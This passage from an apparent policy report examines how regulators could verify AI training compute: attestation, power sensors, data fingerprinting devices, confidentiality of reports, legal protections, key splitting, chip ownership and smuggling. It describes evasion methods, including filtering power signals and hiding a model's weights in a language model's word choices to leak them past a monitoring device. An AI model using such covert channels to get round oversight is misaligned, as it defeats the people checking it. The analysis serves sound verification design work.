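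A developer could also exaggerate its declared work. If it declared 130 million chip-hours for a training run that took 100 million, the accounts would balance and the other 30 million would stay hidden. Repeating some segments on similar chips would show how long the work should take, but Baker and colleagues still list estimating the best possible speed of a declared job as an open research problem.

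#### Sensors outside the chip

Inspectors could use their own electrical sensors, like the clamp that Gargiulo and Kulp tested, instead of trusting readings from the chips. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that inspectors could add such sensors to existing data centres and protect them from tampering, but leaves open how tightly the sensors could limit hidden computing.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a sensor of this kind. He recorded the current flowing to an AI chip for 23.4 hours and taught a program to recognise the declared work, in this case inference and idling, and flag anything that looked different. The program caught at least 99.9 per cent of the short recordings of forbidden training, even with five kinds of disguise. When training alternated with inference, it detected all 188 episodes, typically within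 three seconds.

It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work. At that rate, sensors on 1,000 chips would raise about 2,700 false alarms a day, so inspectors would need a second test before they acted. More seriously, the program depends on an honest recording of the declared work. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the program can learn to treat training as normal and give no sign that anything is wrong.

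Metering a whole building would need less equipment. Power use dips at each training update, which creates a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models how an inspector might find this rhythm in a data centre's total power draw. An operator could remove the signal by filtering out a narrow band of frequencies around the rhythm, leaving the rest of the reading unchanged.

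#### Recording what enters and leaves

Cankaya and colleagues instead propose a device on the data centre's external connections that fingerprints all data going in and out. An inspector could later select some fingerprints and require the developer to show, in a secure facility, that declared work produced the data behind them. A hidden run could still take place, but the developer would struggle to get the finished model out of the data centre.

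The design doesn't require a processor that both sides trust. An optical splitter sends the developer a copy of everything that goes to the inspector, so the developer can confirm that only fingerprints leave. Nobody has built the device yet, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

A developer would still have one way to get data out, by hiding it in a language model's answers, because the model has some freedom in its choice of words. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. Software that made the model's answers exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage.

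Compute accounting can cover only chips that the inspector knows about, so even perfectly balanced accounts for one data centre would not reveal a second one. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) separates the task of finding every chip from the task of checking how known chips are used.

### What works at frontier scale today

No published test has taken any of these methods from start to finish on a frontier training run.

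| Method | Published tests | Ready for a frontier run in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation with confidential computing | Training on one machine with eight B200s | Partly: the feature is on recent chips, but its cost across thousands of machines is unknown |
| Guarantee processor | No working prototype by April 2026 | No |
| Repeating sampled segments | A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on 48 H100s, with everything public | Partly: developers could store fingerprints now, but there is no trusted cluster |
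| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Small image networks, and LoRA fine-tuning of language models | No, except for simple statements about totals |
| Compute accounting | A laboratory test of a current sensor | Partly: providers know the chip-hours, but independent sensors are experimental |

Because each method has weak points, Baker and colleagues recommend using several at once. Drawing on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, they describe six "layers" of verification that don't depend on one another:

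1. security features inside AI chips;
2. devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
3. sensors that measure power and other physical signals;
4. protection and rewards for whistleblowers;
5. interviews with staff;
6. the work of national intelligence agencies.

They conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but that developers could probably get around the three technical layers until the technology improves a great deal. The layers that rely on people could start sooner because they need little new equipment, but their effectiveness is hard to predict because it depends on how many employees know about a hidden run and how loyal those employees are.

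That conclusion is about agreements between rival states, where a whole government might help hide a run. Verification is easier under a know-your-customer rule for rented chips, because the provider is usually a separate company with its own billing records. A developer that lied would have to deceive the provider or persuade it to take part.

Storing fingerprints is the measure developers could take soonest. In the OPEN-1B run, the software took fingerprints at every training step, which used about six seconds of a typical 28-second step. Taking them every few minutes would use much less time. The regulator couldn't check much at first, but with a trusted cluster two years later, it could examine today's runs if the developers had kept the files.

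### Trusting the hardware

Attackers with physical access to a machine have defeated some kinds of secure hardware. This matters more when the developer owns the machines than when an independent provider holds them, because the provider has little reason to help a customer deceive the regulator. Ansari argues that regulators should combine inspections with equipment that shows when it has been tampered with, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear material, rather than wait for hardware that nobody can break into.

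Attestation also depends on the honesty of the chip's manufacturer, which could issue a certificate for a fake chip or build in a hidden weakness. An American regulator might reasonably trust Nvidia not to do this, but a Chinese regulator might not. Google designs many of the chips on which it trains its own models, so it would be vouching for the hardware that reported on its own runs. Open designs would help, but an inspector would still need to confirm that the finished chip matched the design. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which found that no single technique gives enough assurance of this against a highly capable opponent.

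Many chips now in use are too old for these methods. Ge and colleagues say Nvidia's V100 and A100 have no confidential mode, and training on several H100s in that mode is slow. They used the secure area of an ordinary processor to randomly check the work of such chips. These checks added between 4.4 and 14.9 per cent to the time for language-model tasks, whereas doing all the training inside the secure area took eight to nine times as long. They designed the system to check a privacy rule rather than the size of a run, but the result suggests a regulator would not have to wait for companies to replace every old chip.

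### Storing the evidence

Repeating parts of a run requires the developer to keep its most valuable secrets for as long as the regulator might want to check. A snapshot in the format that Donaghy and colleagues used takes about 10 bytes per parameter, so each snapshot of a trillion-parameter model would fill about 10 terabytes, and 30,000 would fill about 300 petabytes. The developer could save a tenth as many, but each check would then repeat ten times as much training.

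A thief who reached this archive would get the finished model and a detailed record of how the developer made it. The regulator need only hold the files' fingerprints, which are useless to a rival, while the developer keeps the files encrypted on its own premises. If the developer loses a file or refuses to produce it, the regulator can treat the segment as false. Developers already save snapshots so they can restart after a breakdown, although they may not keep them all.

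### If the cryptography fails

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

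Outsiders can't rule out that the statement applies to the signatures some chips use, though it doesn't show that attestation is broken. Someone who could forge those signatures could fake a report from a machine that never ran the declared software. They could also backdate it, so regulators would have to keep the original reports they received. Manufacturers could move to the newer standards, but this may be difficult for chips already in use if the signing method is fixed in the hardware.

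Stored commitments depend on hash functions, which work differently from most signature methods, so breaking a signature method would not let a developer change a file and keep the same fingerprint. The statement did not specify whether any hash function was affected, and designs such as *ReplayAudit* assume that nobody can break theirs. A developer could reduce the risk by committing to each file with two unrelated hash functions, since a cheat would then need a substitute file that matched both fingerprints.

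If a thief copies an encrypted archive and the encryption later fails, the developer can't protect the stolen copy by re-encrypting the original.

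## What would a report give away, and who could be trusted to hold it?

A regulator's file would contain far less than a developer's archive of snapshots, but rivals might still want to read it. A leaked bank report of a $14,000 cash deposit mainly harms the privacy of the people it names, whereas a leaked report on a training run can help the developer's competitors. The amount of compute, the dates and the place can each be useful to them, and together they suggest how much the developer has committed to its next model and when that model will be ready.

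### Why removing the name isn't enough

One precaution is to leave out the customer's name. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that auditors of the largest data centres could receive detailed, anonymised usage reports and check that these match what they find in their inspections.

Anonymity depends on how many candidates a record could match. In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that a date of birth, a sex and a five-digit postcode were enough to single out 87 per cent of Americans. If each fact rules out half the remaining candidates, four facts can identify one company among sixteen, while it takes about 24 to identify one report among the 20.9 million currency transaction reports of 2023.

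Suppose twelve developers in the world can train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. An entry from the regulator's file leaks after an official has removed the name: "1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 4 May to 30 July, 24,000 Nvidia B200 chips, Ohio". A rival developer could work through it like this:

| What the entry shows | What the rival already knows | Developers left |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Which companies can afford such a run | 12 |
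| Ohio | Which cloud company has a big enough site there, and who has announced contracts with it | 5 |
| Nvidia B200 chips | Which of the five use other chips for training | 3 |
| 4 May to 30 July | What the rival itself was doing, as it is one of the three | 2 |
| A run that ended in July | Which of the two released a new model that autumn | 1 |

The rival now knows which developer trained the new model and how much compute it took. If the entry had given only the year and "more than 10²⁶ FLOP", all twelve developers would have remained possible. But even a year and a size band can identify a company that is unusual enough, such as the only developer to pass 10²⁷ FLOP that year.

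### What each part of a report reveals

A regulator that needs to know who trained a model can't accept anonymous reports, but it can ask for less precise information in the report's other fields and leave some of the detail with the provider.

| Field | Use to the regulator | Harm if it leaks | Less revealing form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Shows who is responsible, and allows totals from several providers to be added up | Reveals a provider's customers, and the home addresses and identity numbers of their owners | A company identifier, while the provider keeps the personal documents |
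| Size | Shows whether the run passed the threshold | Reveals budget, strategy and efficiency | A band, such as 1 to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Dates | Give warning before the model is finished | Hint at the release date | The quarter, with exact dates in a sealed entry |
| Site | Tells inspectors where to count chips | Helps spies and saboteurs, and may identify the customer | The country, while the provider keeps the address |
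| Chip type and number | Let the regulator check the FLOP calculation | Reveal supply deals and choice of hardware | A band of total processing performance |
| Stated purpose | Separates training from serving customers | Reveals product plans | A choice from a short list, such as "training" or "inference" |

A site's location is not always secret. A building that uses as much power as a town is hard to hide, and one American export programme was designed to name approved data centres and their locations in the regulations, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Still, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists the disclosure of chip locations among the reasons that owners might oppose inspections. Who will use a site, and when, is more sensitive. Tom's Hardware's *Many talks between data center developers and local governments* reports that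 companies keep these negotiations under non-disclosure agreements, partly, they argue, to avoid breaking insider-trading rules. A leaked report could also let someone trade on a company's plans.

Developers may also claim secrecy for too much information. Under American law, information that others can readily find out is not a trade secret. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that companies often claim secrecy for their software and no one can test the claim, because testing it would require disclosure. A regulator could make developers explain which fields are sensitive and for how long. For example, the start date of a run is very sensitive before the model comes out but much less so a year later.

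Delayed filing would keep dates secret, but the regulator would lose its early warning. A compromise is to file on time but seal the sensitive fields, which the regulator could open only for a specific reason, such as a serious incident. The arrival of a sealed entry could still reveal that a run had begun, so every large customer would have to file one each month, whether or not it was training anything.

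Officials can't notice anything odd in an entry while it is sealed. Sealing therefore suits exact dates and sites better than names and size bands, which the regulator needs from the start.

### What the law protects

The United States has three main legal protections for business information that companies give the government, and they differ in strength.

The Trade Secrets Act, titled *Disclosure of confidential information generally* in the U.S. Code, makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose, without legal authority, trade secrets, "confidential statistical data" or the sources of a company's income and spending. That is probably broad enough to cover a FLOP total. Offenders face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must be fired.

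The Act does not bind a cloud company's staff, state officials or foreign governments. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) the Supreme Court held that a company can't sue under the Act, but can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release its data. The Court also accepted that a regulation can authorize disclosure if Congress gave the agency the power to make that regulation. Prosecutions are rare. In August 2026 TRAC Reports, which collects data on federal cases, listed two for the fiscal year.

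Public-records law is the second protection. Anyone may request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, but its Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information qualifies if its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A developer would have a good claim as long as it had not publicized its compute totals. But the exemption doesn't require agencies to withhold information. Disclosure could not be undone, though the Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a company may be entitled to compensation if the government publishes its secrets after promising confidentiality.

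The U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section on export controls goes further, requiring the Commerce Department to withhold from the public whatever it obtains through licence applications, record-keeping duties, required reports or investigations. The Secretary of Commerce may release this information only after deciding that release is in the national interest. Congress and its audit office can still see it, and a congressional committee can vote to publish it.

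This protection mainly keeps information from the public, not from the rest of the government. The same section requires officials to share relevant information with other agencies that enforce export controls, and lets them share it with any other agency case by case. The Justice Department's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* similarly concluded that an earlier version of the law did not stop the Commerce Department from passing confidential trade information to law enforcement and intelligence agencies.

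The gap in protection is larger for reports on American developers. The export clause covers only information that the government obtains under export law. If an American company trains a model on chips in Texas, nothing crosses a border, so a report on the run would need a different legal basis and would not automatically get the same secrecy. Congress could write a similar clause into a new law, as it did for filings on sensitive foreign investments. But that clause, in the U.S. Code, allows officials to publish anonymised data when they judge that it serves national security. With only a dozen developers, readers could work out which one the data described, and the exception could defeat the clause's other protections.

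The EU AI Act's *Article 78* requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and source code. Authorities may ask only for data that is "strictly necessary", must secure it, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion limits what a thief could find, but American law has no general duty to delete. The European duty could conflict with a scheme in which a regulator keeps fingerprints of a run for years in case it later wants to check them, unless the law states that purpose from the start.

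Article 78 has exceptions too. One, which is desirable, preserves EU legal protections for journalists and for whistleblowers who reveal wrongdoing. Another lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators in other countries that have agreed to protect it adequately. A developer would then depend on the security of governments it never reported to. The article sets no penalty of its own for an official who leaks.

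American tax law offers a stricter model than any of these. After President Nixon's White House tried to use tax records against his opponents, Congress passed a law in 1976 that limits access to the recipients and purposes it names. An official who leaks a tax return can go to prison for five years, and the taxpayer can sue for damages. Charles Littlejohn, a contractor for the tax service, still leaked the returns of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy Americans, and was sentenced to the full five years in January 2024.

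### How chemical weapons inspectors protect company secrets

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, international inspectors visit private factories. Many ordinary chemicals can also be used to make weapons, so the inspections cover companies that make goods such as pesticides and plastics. These companies worry about industrial espionage. Al Ramiah and colleagues use the convention as a model for compute and propose site audits, surprise inspections and usage logs linked to customers' verified identities.

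The convention's rules on secrecy are detailed. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* binds the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the inspections:

- It may require only the minimum information it needs, and inspectors may not record unrelated things they happen to see.
- Photographs and plans that inspectors need only for one factory can stay there under lock and key.
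- As far as possible, staff store data in a form that doesn't directly identify the factory.
- An inspection report may contain only facts relevant to compliance.
- Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. A government gets 30 days' notice before an employee receives clearance to see confidential information about sites in its territory.

Governments can classify the information they submit, and the OPCW's *Section M* (2008) links the level of protection to the classification.

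"Managed access" governs what inspectors see inside a sensitive site. The company may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also restrict sample analysis to testing for particular chemicals, and let inspectors pick a few rooms at random instead of seeing all of them. If it refuses access to something, its government must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that nothing there breaks the rules. Nuclear inspectors have used similar methods. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* explains that under the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, the host opened the front of a missile but draped a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

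Much of this would work in a data centre. Inspectors could choose racks at random and count the chips without logging in to any machine. They could read the provider's usage logs in a locked room on site and leave with only a statement that the logs matched the report, so the logs would never reach a government database.

The comparison with chemical inspections fails for the size of a run, because the inspector wants to know how much computing took place and that is one of the things the developer wants to hide. A chemical inspector wants to know whether a factory is making a weapon, and doesn't need an honest company's pesticide recipe to find out. Covers and locked rooms can protect the developer's code and data, but only a size band or a zero-knowledge proof can keep the exact total from the inspector.

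The Chemical Weapons Convention's strictest form of inspection is the "challenge inspection", which one member can demand of another at short notice, but no member is known to have done so. Inspectors have routinely visited factories for decades, which is better evidence that companies can tolerate them. Companies also had some influence over the rules, since the main American trade association for chemical manufacturers advised the negotiators and supported ratification.

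The organisation's own files are a target. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers in a car park next to its headquarters in The Hague, with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. Under the annex, if secrets get out, the organisation can discipline its staff and, in serious cases, waive their legal immunity. But the organisation itself is not liable, so a company whose secrets leak can't expect compensation from it.

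### Who should hold the reports

Whoever holds the reports needs the expertise to understand them and enough independence to resist people who want to use them for other purposes, and no existing body is an easy choice.

Egan and Heim, as well as Heim and colleagues, favour a central unit in the US Department of Commerce, which would sit near the department's technical standards agency and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS already deals with chip makers and cloud companies and handles similar information. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* shows that companies seeking licences must already name certain remote users of the chips.

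But the department's main job is to promote American business, which gives foreign developers a reason to distrust it. It also negotiated the government's stake of nearly 10 per cent in Intel, which competes with the chip makers that supply most AI developers. BIS is also subject to political influence, since the White House's National Security Council and the Treasury wrote its latest rule on remote access. The department has had security breaches too. In 2006 BIS had to replace hundreds of machines after an intrusion that investigators traced to servers in China, and in 2023 hackers linked to China read the Commerce Secretary's email after breaking into Microsoft's cloud.

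An AI security institute, such as Britain's, would understand the reports best. Its staff test unreleased models, and developers already trust it with some secrets. But Britain set up its institute without powers to compel companies, and developers might share less if its testers could use what they learned to question compute reports. Experts also move between such institutes and AI companies, which creates a risk of leaks. Employees of the American audit regulator leaked its confidential list of planned inspections to the accounting firm KPMG, which had hired one of their former colleagues. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

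A financial intelligence unit like FinCEN has decades of experience with confidential reports and records who searches its database. Its weakness is that hundreds of agencies can search the reports directly. They need that access because millions of reports might bear on any local investigation, but a few dozen compute reports a year would not justify it. A new unit could borrow FinCEN's secrecy rules and limit access to perhaps twenty people. The reports could still be stolen if the unit were in the Treasury, where Chinese hackers broke into workstations in December 2024.

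An independent auditor would keep the reports outside government unless there was a reason to hand them over. This would reassure developers that fear political misuse, for example by an administration that wants to punish a company for its public statements. But an auditor that a developer chooses and pays has a reason to please its client. The regulator could instead appoint auditors and charge all developers for them. Auditors would also need security that could resist foreign intelligence services, and few private firms have it.

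The government also buys from AI companies, which is a problem whichever public body holds the reports. In 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A buyer that knew how much spare compute each company had, or how far its next model had progressed, would have an advantage in negotiations. The law could forbid using the reports in buying decisions, just as it could bar tax officials and antitrust investigators from searching them without a court order.

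Foreign customers have a further concern because, as Heim and colleagues observe, governments would have strong incentives to misuse any access they gained to other countries' AI developers. They cite a 2017 Chinese law that obliges companies to help the intelligence services, and American surveillance orders that covered more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts in 2022. They suggest that an American provider could report a customer from an allied country to that country's own government, which would share some of the information with the American government. A French laboratory might accept this more readily, but a report could leak from each additional government involved.

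### Dividing the key

Legislators could give several bodies a share each of the key to the sealed entries. No body could then open the entries alone, so legislators wouldn't have to trust any one of them completely. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979.

Suppose the key is the number 7. The developer's software picks a secret random number, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. It then gives each of three holders one point on the line:

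- the regulator gets x = 1, y = 10;
- an independent auditor gets x = 2, y = 13;
- a court gets x = 3, y = 16.

Any two holders can draw the line through their points and find the key, 7, where it crosses x = 0. A holder with only one point learns nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a line that passes through that point. Real systems use the same principle with very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock.

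A regulator with a good reason to read an entry would then have to persuade either the auditor or the court. A thief would have to break into two organisations, and the scheme would still work if one holder lost its share. The holders would need to test the shares on receipt, in case a dishonest developer had handed out points that didn't lie on one line. They would also have to be independent of one another, because if two of the three took orders from the same minister, the scheme would protect developers from hackers but not from the government.

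Baker and colleagues recommend a similar safeguard for equipment that can shut down chips, requiring several parties to approve its use. They warn that verification without such limits could expose sensitive information and concentrate power.

### Should the customer know?

Banks do not tell clients when they file suspicious activity reports about them, to avoid warning suspects. That reason does not apply to a report triggered by the size of a training run, because the developer already knows how much compute it used and the report is not an accusation.

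The provider should therefore send the customer a copy, so that the customer can correct mistakes and mark the parts it considers trade secrets while they can still be protected. The mistakes could be large. A provider that assumed 40 per cent utilisation for a run dominated by reinforcement learning could overstate the total about eightfold.

Keeping a report secret from the customer makes more sense when the provider suspects deception, such as a customer hiding its real owner. Even then, the secrecy could have a time limit. In 2016 Microsoft sued the US government over open-ended orders that stopped it from telling cloud customers that investigators had obtained their data. It dropped the case the following year, after the Justice Department generally limited such orders to one year. A compute law could adopt the same limit and let a judge extend it.

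The government should also notify customers before it discloses their information to others. *Confidentiality of information*, a section of the U.S. Code that helps implement the Chemical Weapons Convention, generally requires officials to notify a company before they release its confidential information in the national interest. The related regulations, reproduced by CustomsMobile, close enforcement hearings to the public unless the judge finds good cause to open them.

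Providers would need immunity from lawsuits when they file reports, as banks have. Unlike the banks' immunity, it should also cover a provider that calculates carefully and concludes that a customer is below the threshold. It should not cover a provider that hands over more than the law requires, or whose own employees leak the report.

### How much to publish

Egan and Heim expected industry to react strongly to any rule that significantly affected customers' privacy, and compared this to the 2016 dispute between Apple and the FBI over unlocking an iPhone. They proposed using only information that providers already have. Heim and colleagues would go further and let providers keep most of what they measure, reporting it only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would keep more secrets from the state, but it would require the same judgements about suspicion that led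 banks to report defensively.

Industry and privacy advocates object most strongly to rules that cover every cloud customer. Heim and colleagues cite a 2023 report by a committee of telecommunications executives that advises the American president. The report criticised the plan to identify all foreign customers as ineffective against hackers, harmful to privacy and bad for American providers' sales. A rule that covers only the largest users avoids most of these objections, but it would still collect home addresses and identity numbers from directors and owners. European privacy law protects that personal information, though not a company's FLOP total. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* doubts that monitoring how customers use finished models would be legally or commercially viable on the scale required, even with techniques that protect privacy.

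Others think developers already keep too much secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies' silence about training data can conceal bad practice, such as the use of unlicensed material, and makes it harder for outsiders to assess safety. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) says companies can frustrate the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act by calling basic facts about their systems proprietary. If all developers had to publish the same figures at the same time, none would suffer alone for disclosing them. Publication would also reduce the need to trust a custodian, because employees, investors and researchers could spot a false figure.

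These arguments are more convincing for finished models than for runs in progress. Outsiders already estimate the compute behind released models, so rivals would learn little from an official size band published a year later. Publicly announcing the start of a run would reveal a lot, while telling the regulator privately would provide most of the safety benefit.

The AI Act already gives different audiences different amounts of information. As Margoni and King (2026) describe in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, authorities receive sensitive material in confidence, companies that build on a model get what they need to use it, and the public gets a summary of the training data. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends a similar division for AI developers' internal use of their own models, with summaries made public and details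 shared through secure channels.

A compute regulator could publish similar yearly statistics, but it would have to be careful with totals. If it announced that three developers used a total of 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer that used 5 × 10²⁶ would know that the other two used 4 × 10²⁶ between them. With only two developers, each could calculate the other's figure. Statistical offices face the same problem with industries that have few companies, and withhold or merge the affected figures.

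## What about purchased chips, companies' own data centres and foreign providers?

A bank's report on a client is credible partly because the bank is independent of the client. Many of the largest AI developers do not get their computing power from an independent company. They train models on their parent company's machines or rent machines from a cloud company that owns shares in the developer.

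### Who owns the chips that frontier developers use

Epoch AI has estimated how much computing power five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 chip equivalents.

| Developer | Millions of H100 equivalents | 90 per cent range | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | Cloud companies, including its shareholder Microsoft |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | Its parent company, Google |
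| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | Cloud companies, including its shareholders Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | Its parent company, Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | Its parent company, SpaceX |

On these figures, the three developers that belong to chip owners used about 52 per cent of the total, and the two that rent used 48 per cent. The true split could differ by several percentage points either way, because the ranges are wide and Meta also rents some chips.

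Much of the rented half comes from the developers' own investors. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft was left with a stake of about 27 per cent. Amazon and Google have each put billions of dollars into Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest in it as well. Sometimes the customer owns part of the supplier, as when OpenAI received shares in CoreWeave along with a contract to rent its chips. Epoch AI's estimates don't divide the rented compute by supplier, so the share that developers rent from suppliers with no ownership ties to them is uncertain. It is probably well under half of the total.

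That share could shrink further. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in owning compute, and Epoch AI noted that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. SpaceX, however, now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, which compete with its own AI laboratory.

### When a developer reports on itself

When a cloud company rents chips to an outside customer, both have a reason to count the hours correctly, because one pays the other for them. Google DeepMind and the people who run Google's data centres, however, answer to the same chief executive. A law could require Google's cloud business to report on DeepMind as it would on any other customer, but Google would in effect be reporting on itself. One of the main limitations of providers' records, according to Ansari, is that they do not cover chips that a developer runs on its own premises. For such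 a developer, know-your-customer rules would add little to the European and Californian laws, under which developers already calculate their own computing totals.

A compute provider that owns shares in its customer falls between an independent provider and a company that runs its own data centre. Amazon would lose money if a regulator stopped Anthropic's work, so it has a reason to overlook a problem. But it is a separate company with its own auditors, and hiding a large customer's usage could mean falsifying the revenue it reports to investors.

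In the United States, the Federal Reserve Act generally limits a bank's loans to any one affiliate to 10 per cent of the bank's capital, and requires the two to deal on market terms. A similar cap would make no sense for Google's use of its own chips, but a compute law could require an outside auditor to check any report in which the provider and the developer have a common owner or a large shareholding in each other.

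In-house computing has one advantage for secrecy, since no competing provider learns anything about the run. But inspectors would have difficulty finding a number that the developer didn't supply. They could use compute accounting if they knew how many chips the developer had, which they might learn from the company that sold the chips.

### What sellers know about buyers

Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips outside China. According to Epoch AI, it has disclosed that its top four or five customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. A regulator could therefore learn a great deal from Nvidia's sales to a few customers. Many of the remaining chips pass through server makers, distributors and resellers, so Nvidia may never deal with the company that installs them.

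Google and Amazon also design AI chips and use many of them in their own data centres. A rule about sales would miss the chips they keep. The regulator would have to get delivery figures from the companies that help design and manufacture them.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told sellers in May 2025 what to look for. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, describes eleven new "red flags". A seller should be concerned if, for example:

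- it can't find out where the chips will go or where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters;
- the data centre can't confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space to run the chips;
- a buyer that rents out computing power can't confirm that its users do not have their headquarters in China.

The same guidance recommends closer scrutiny of data centres with at least 10 megawatts of capacity for advanced chips. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 10 megawatts can run roughly 7,000 of them. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold, in about six weeks, so 10 megawatts is a sensible level for an early warning.

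Morgan Lewis warns that a buyer's signed promise can't by itself overcome other signs of a violation. In July 2025 an exporter agreed to pay $140 million over violations for which BIS relied on the exporter's "reason to know", the first settlement of this kind. Large penalties give sellers a strong reason to ask questions, but sellers ask most of them before delivery and do little checking afterwards.

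### Selling chips to China under the January 2026 rule

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) contains the most detailed customer checks attached to chip sales. Before January 2026, BIS normally refused licences to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. It now considers applications for the H200 and less powerful chips case by case if the exporter meets a long list of conditions.

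Several of these protect American supply. A product's shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of its maker's shipments to customers in the United States, measured by total processing performance. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from each batch to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims.

Other conditions concern the people who will use the chips. The exporter must obtain a description of the Chinese buyer's know-your-customer procedures and send it to BIS, along with details of physical security at the site. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must list any intended remote users in China and seven other places. It must also verify that the buyer and those it rents to will not:

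- give military, intelligence or blacklisted users remote access to the chips, or to algorithms trained on them;
- transfer model parameters trained on the chips to anyone who is not named in the application, unless BIS agrees.

This means a Chinese cloud company has to tell the chip exporter who its customers are, and the exporter passes the names to the US government. The cloud company might reasonably object that the exporter could use the list to sell to those customers directly. BIS could avoid this by letting the cloud company either send the list straight to BIS or encrypt the names so that only BIS can read them.

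The promise about model parameters goes further than any bank's duty, because it covers what happens to a product made with the service. It is also hard to check, because the exporter can't see a file leave a data centre in China and the rule requires no measurement of training runs. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the applications by whatever methods it considers appropriate, but does not specify them.

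Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), so there may be little experience to learn from.

### How many chips go astray

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

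Criminal cases give some idea of the quantities:

- In 2025 a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. The authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash.
- In November 2025 prosecutors announced charges over chips sent through Malaysia and Thailand, a case that *US Panel Advances Chip Security Act to Block AI Semiconductor Smuggling* also describes. They said about 400 older chips had reached China and that officials had stopped later shipments.
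- In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people over an alleged plot to send China AI chips worth $2.5 billion, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

At about $40,000 a chip, including the server, $2.5 billion would buy some 60,000 chips. If they were all H100s in a single data centre, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about seven weeks at 40 per cent utilisation. The charges suggest that diverted chips can provide enough computing power for a frontier model, and no know-your-customer report would cover them. But the charges don't show that such a run took place, or that all of the chips arrived.

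Cases show only what investigators found. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because little is known about where chips go after a sale.

### Following a chip after the sale

Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend a global register of chips as one remedy, together with checks on buyers and a record of who has owned each chip. The manufacturer would enter each chip's serial number and first buyer, and owners would report when they sold, moved or scrapped a chip. Inspectors could then visit a sample of sites and check the chips' serial numbers against the register.

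A register would give a regulator an upper limit on how much computing any owner could do, without revealing what the chips had computed. But if a rival learned that a developer had received 50,000 of the newest chips in March, it could guess when the developer's next large training run would start. The register would therefore need the same protection as reports on training runs, and perhaps the same size bands.

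Another remedy is to check a chip's location over the internet. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a key that never leaves the hardware, and the server times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 750 kilometres. A reply from Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 30 milliseconds.

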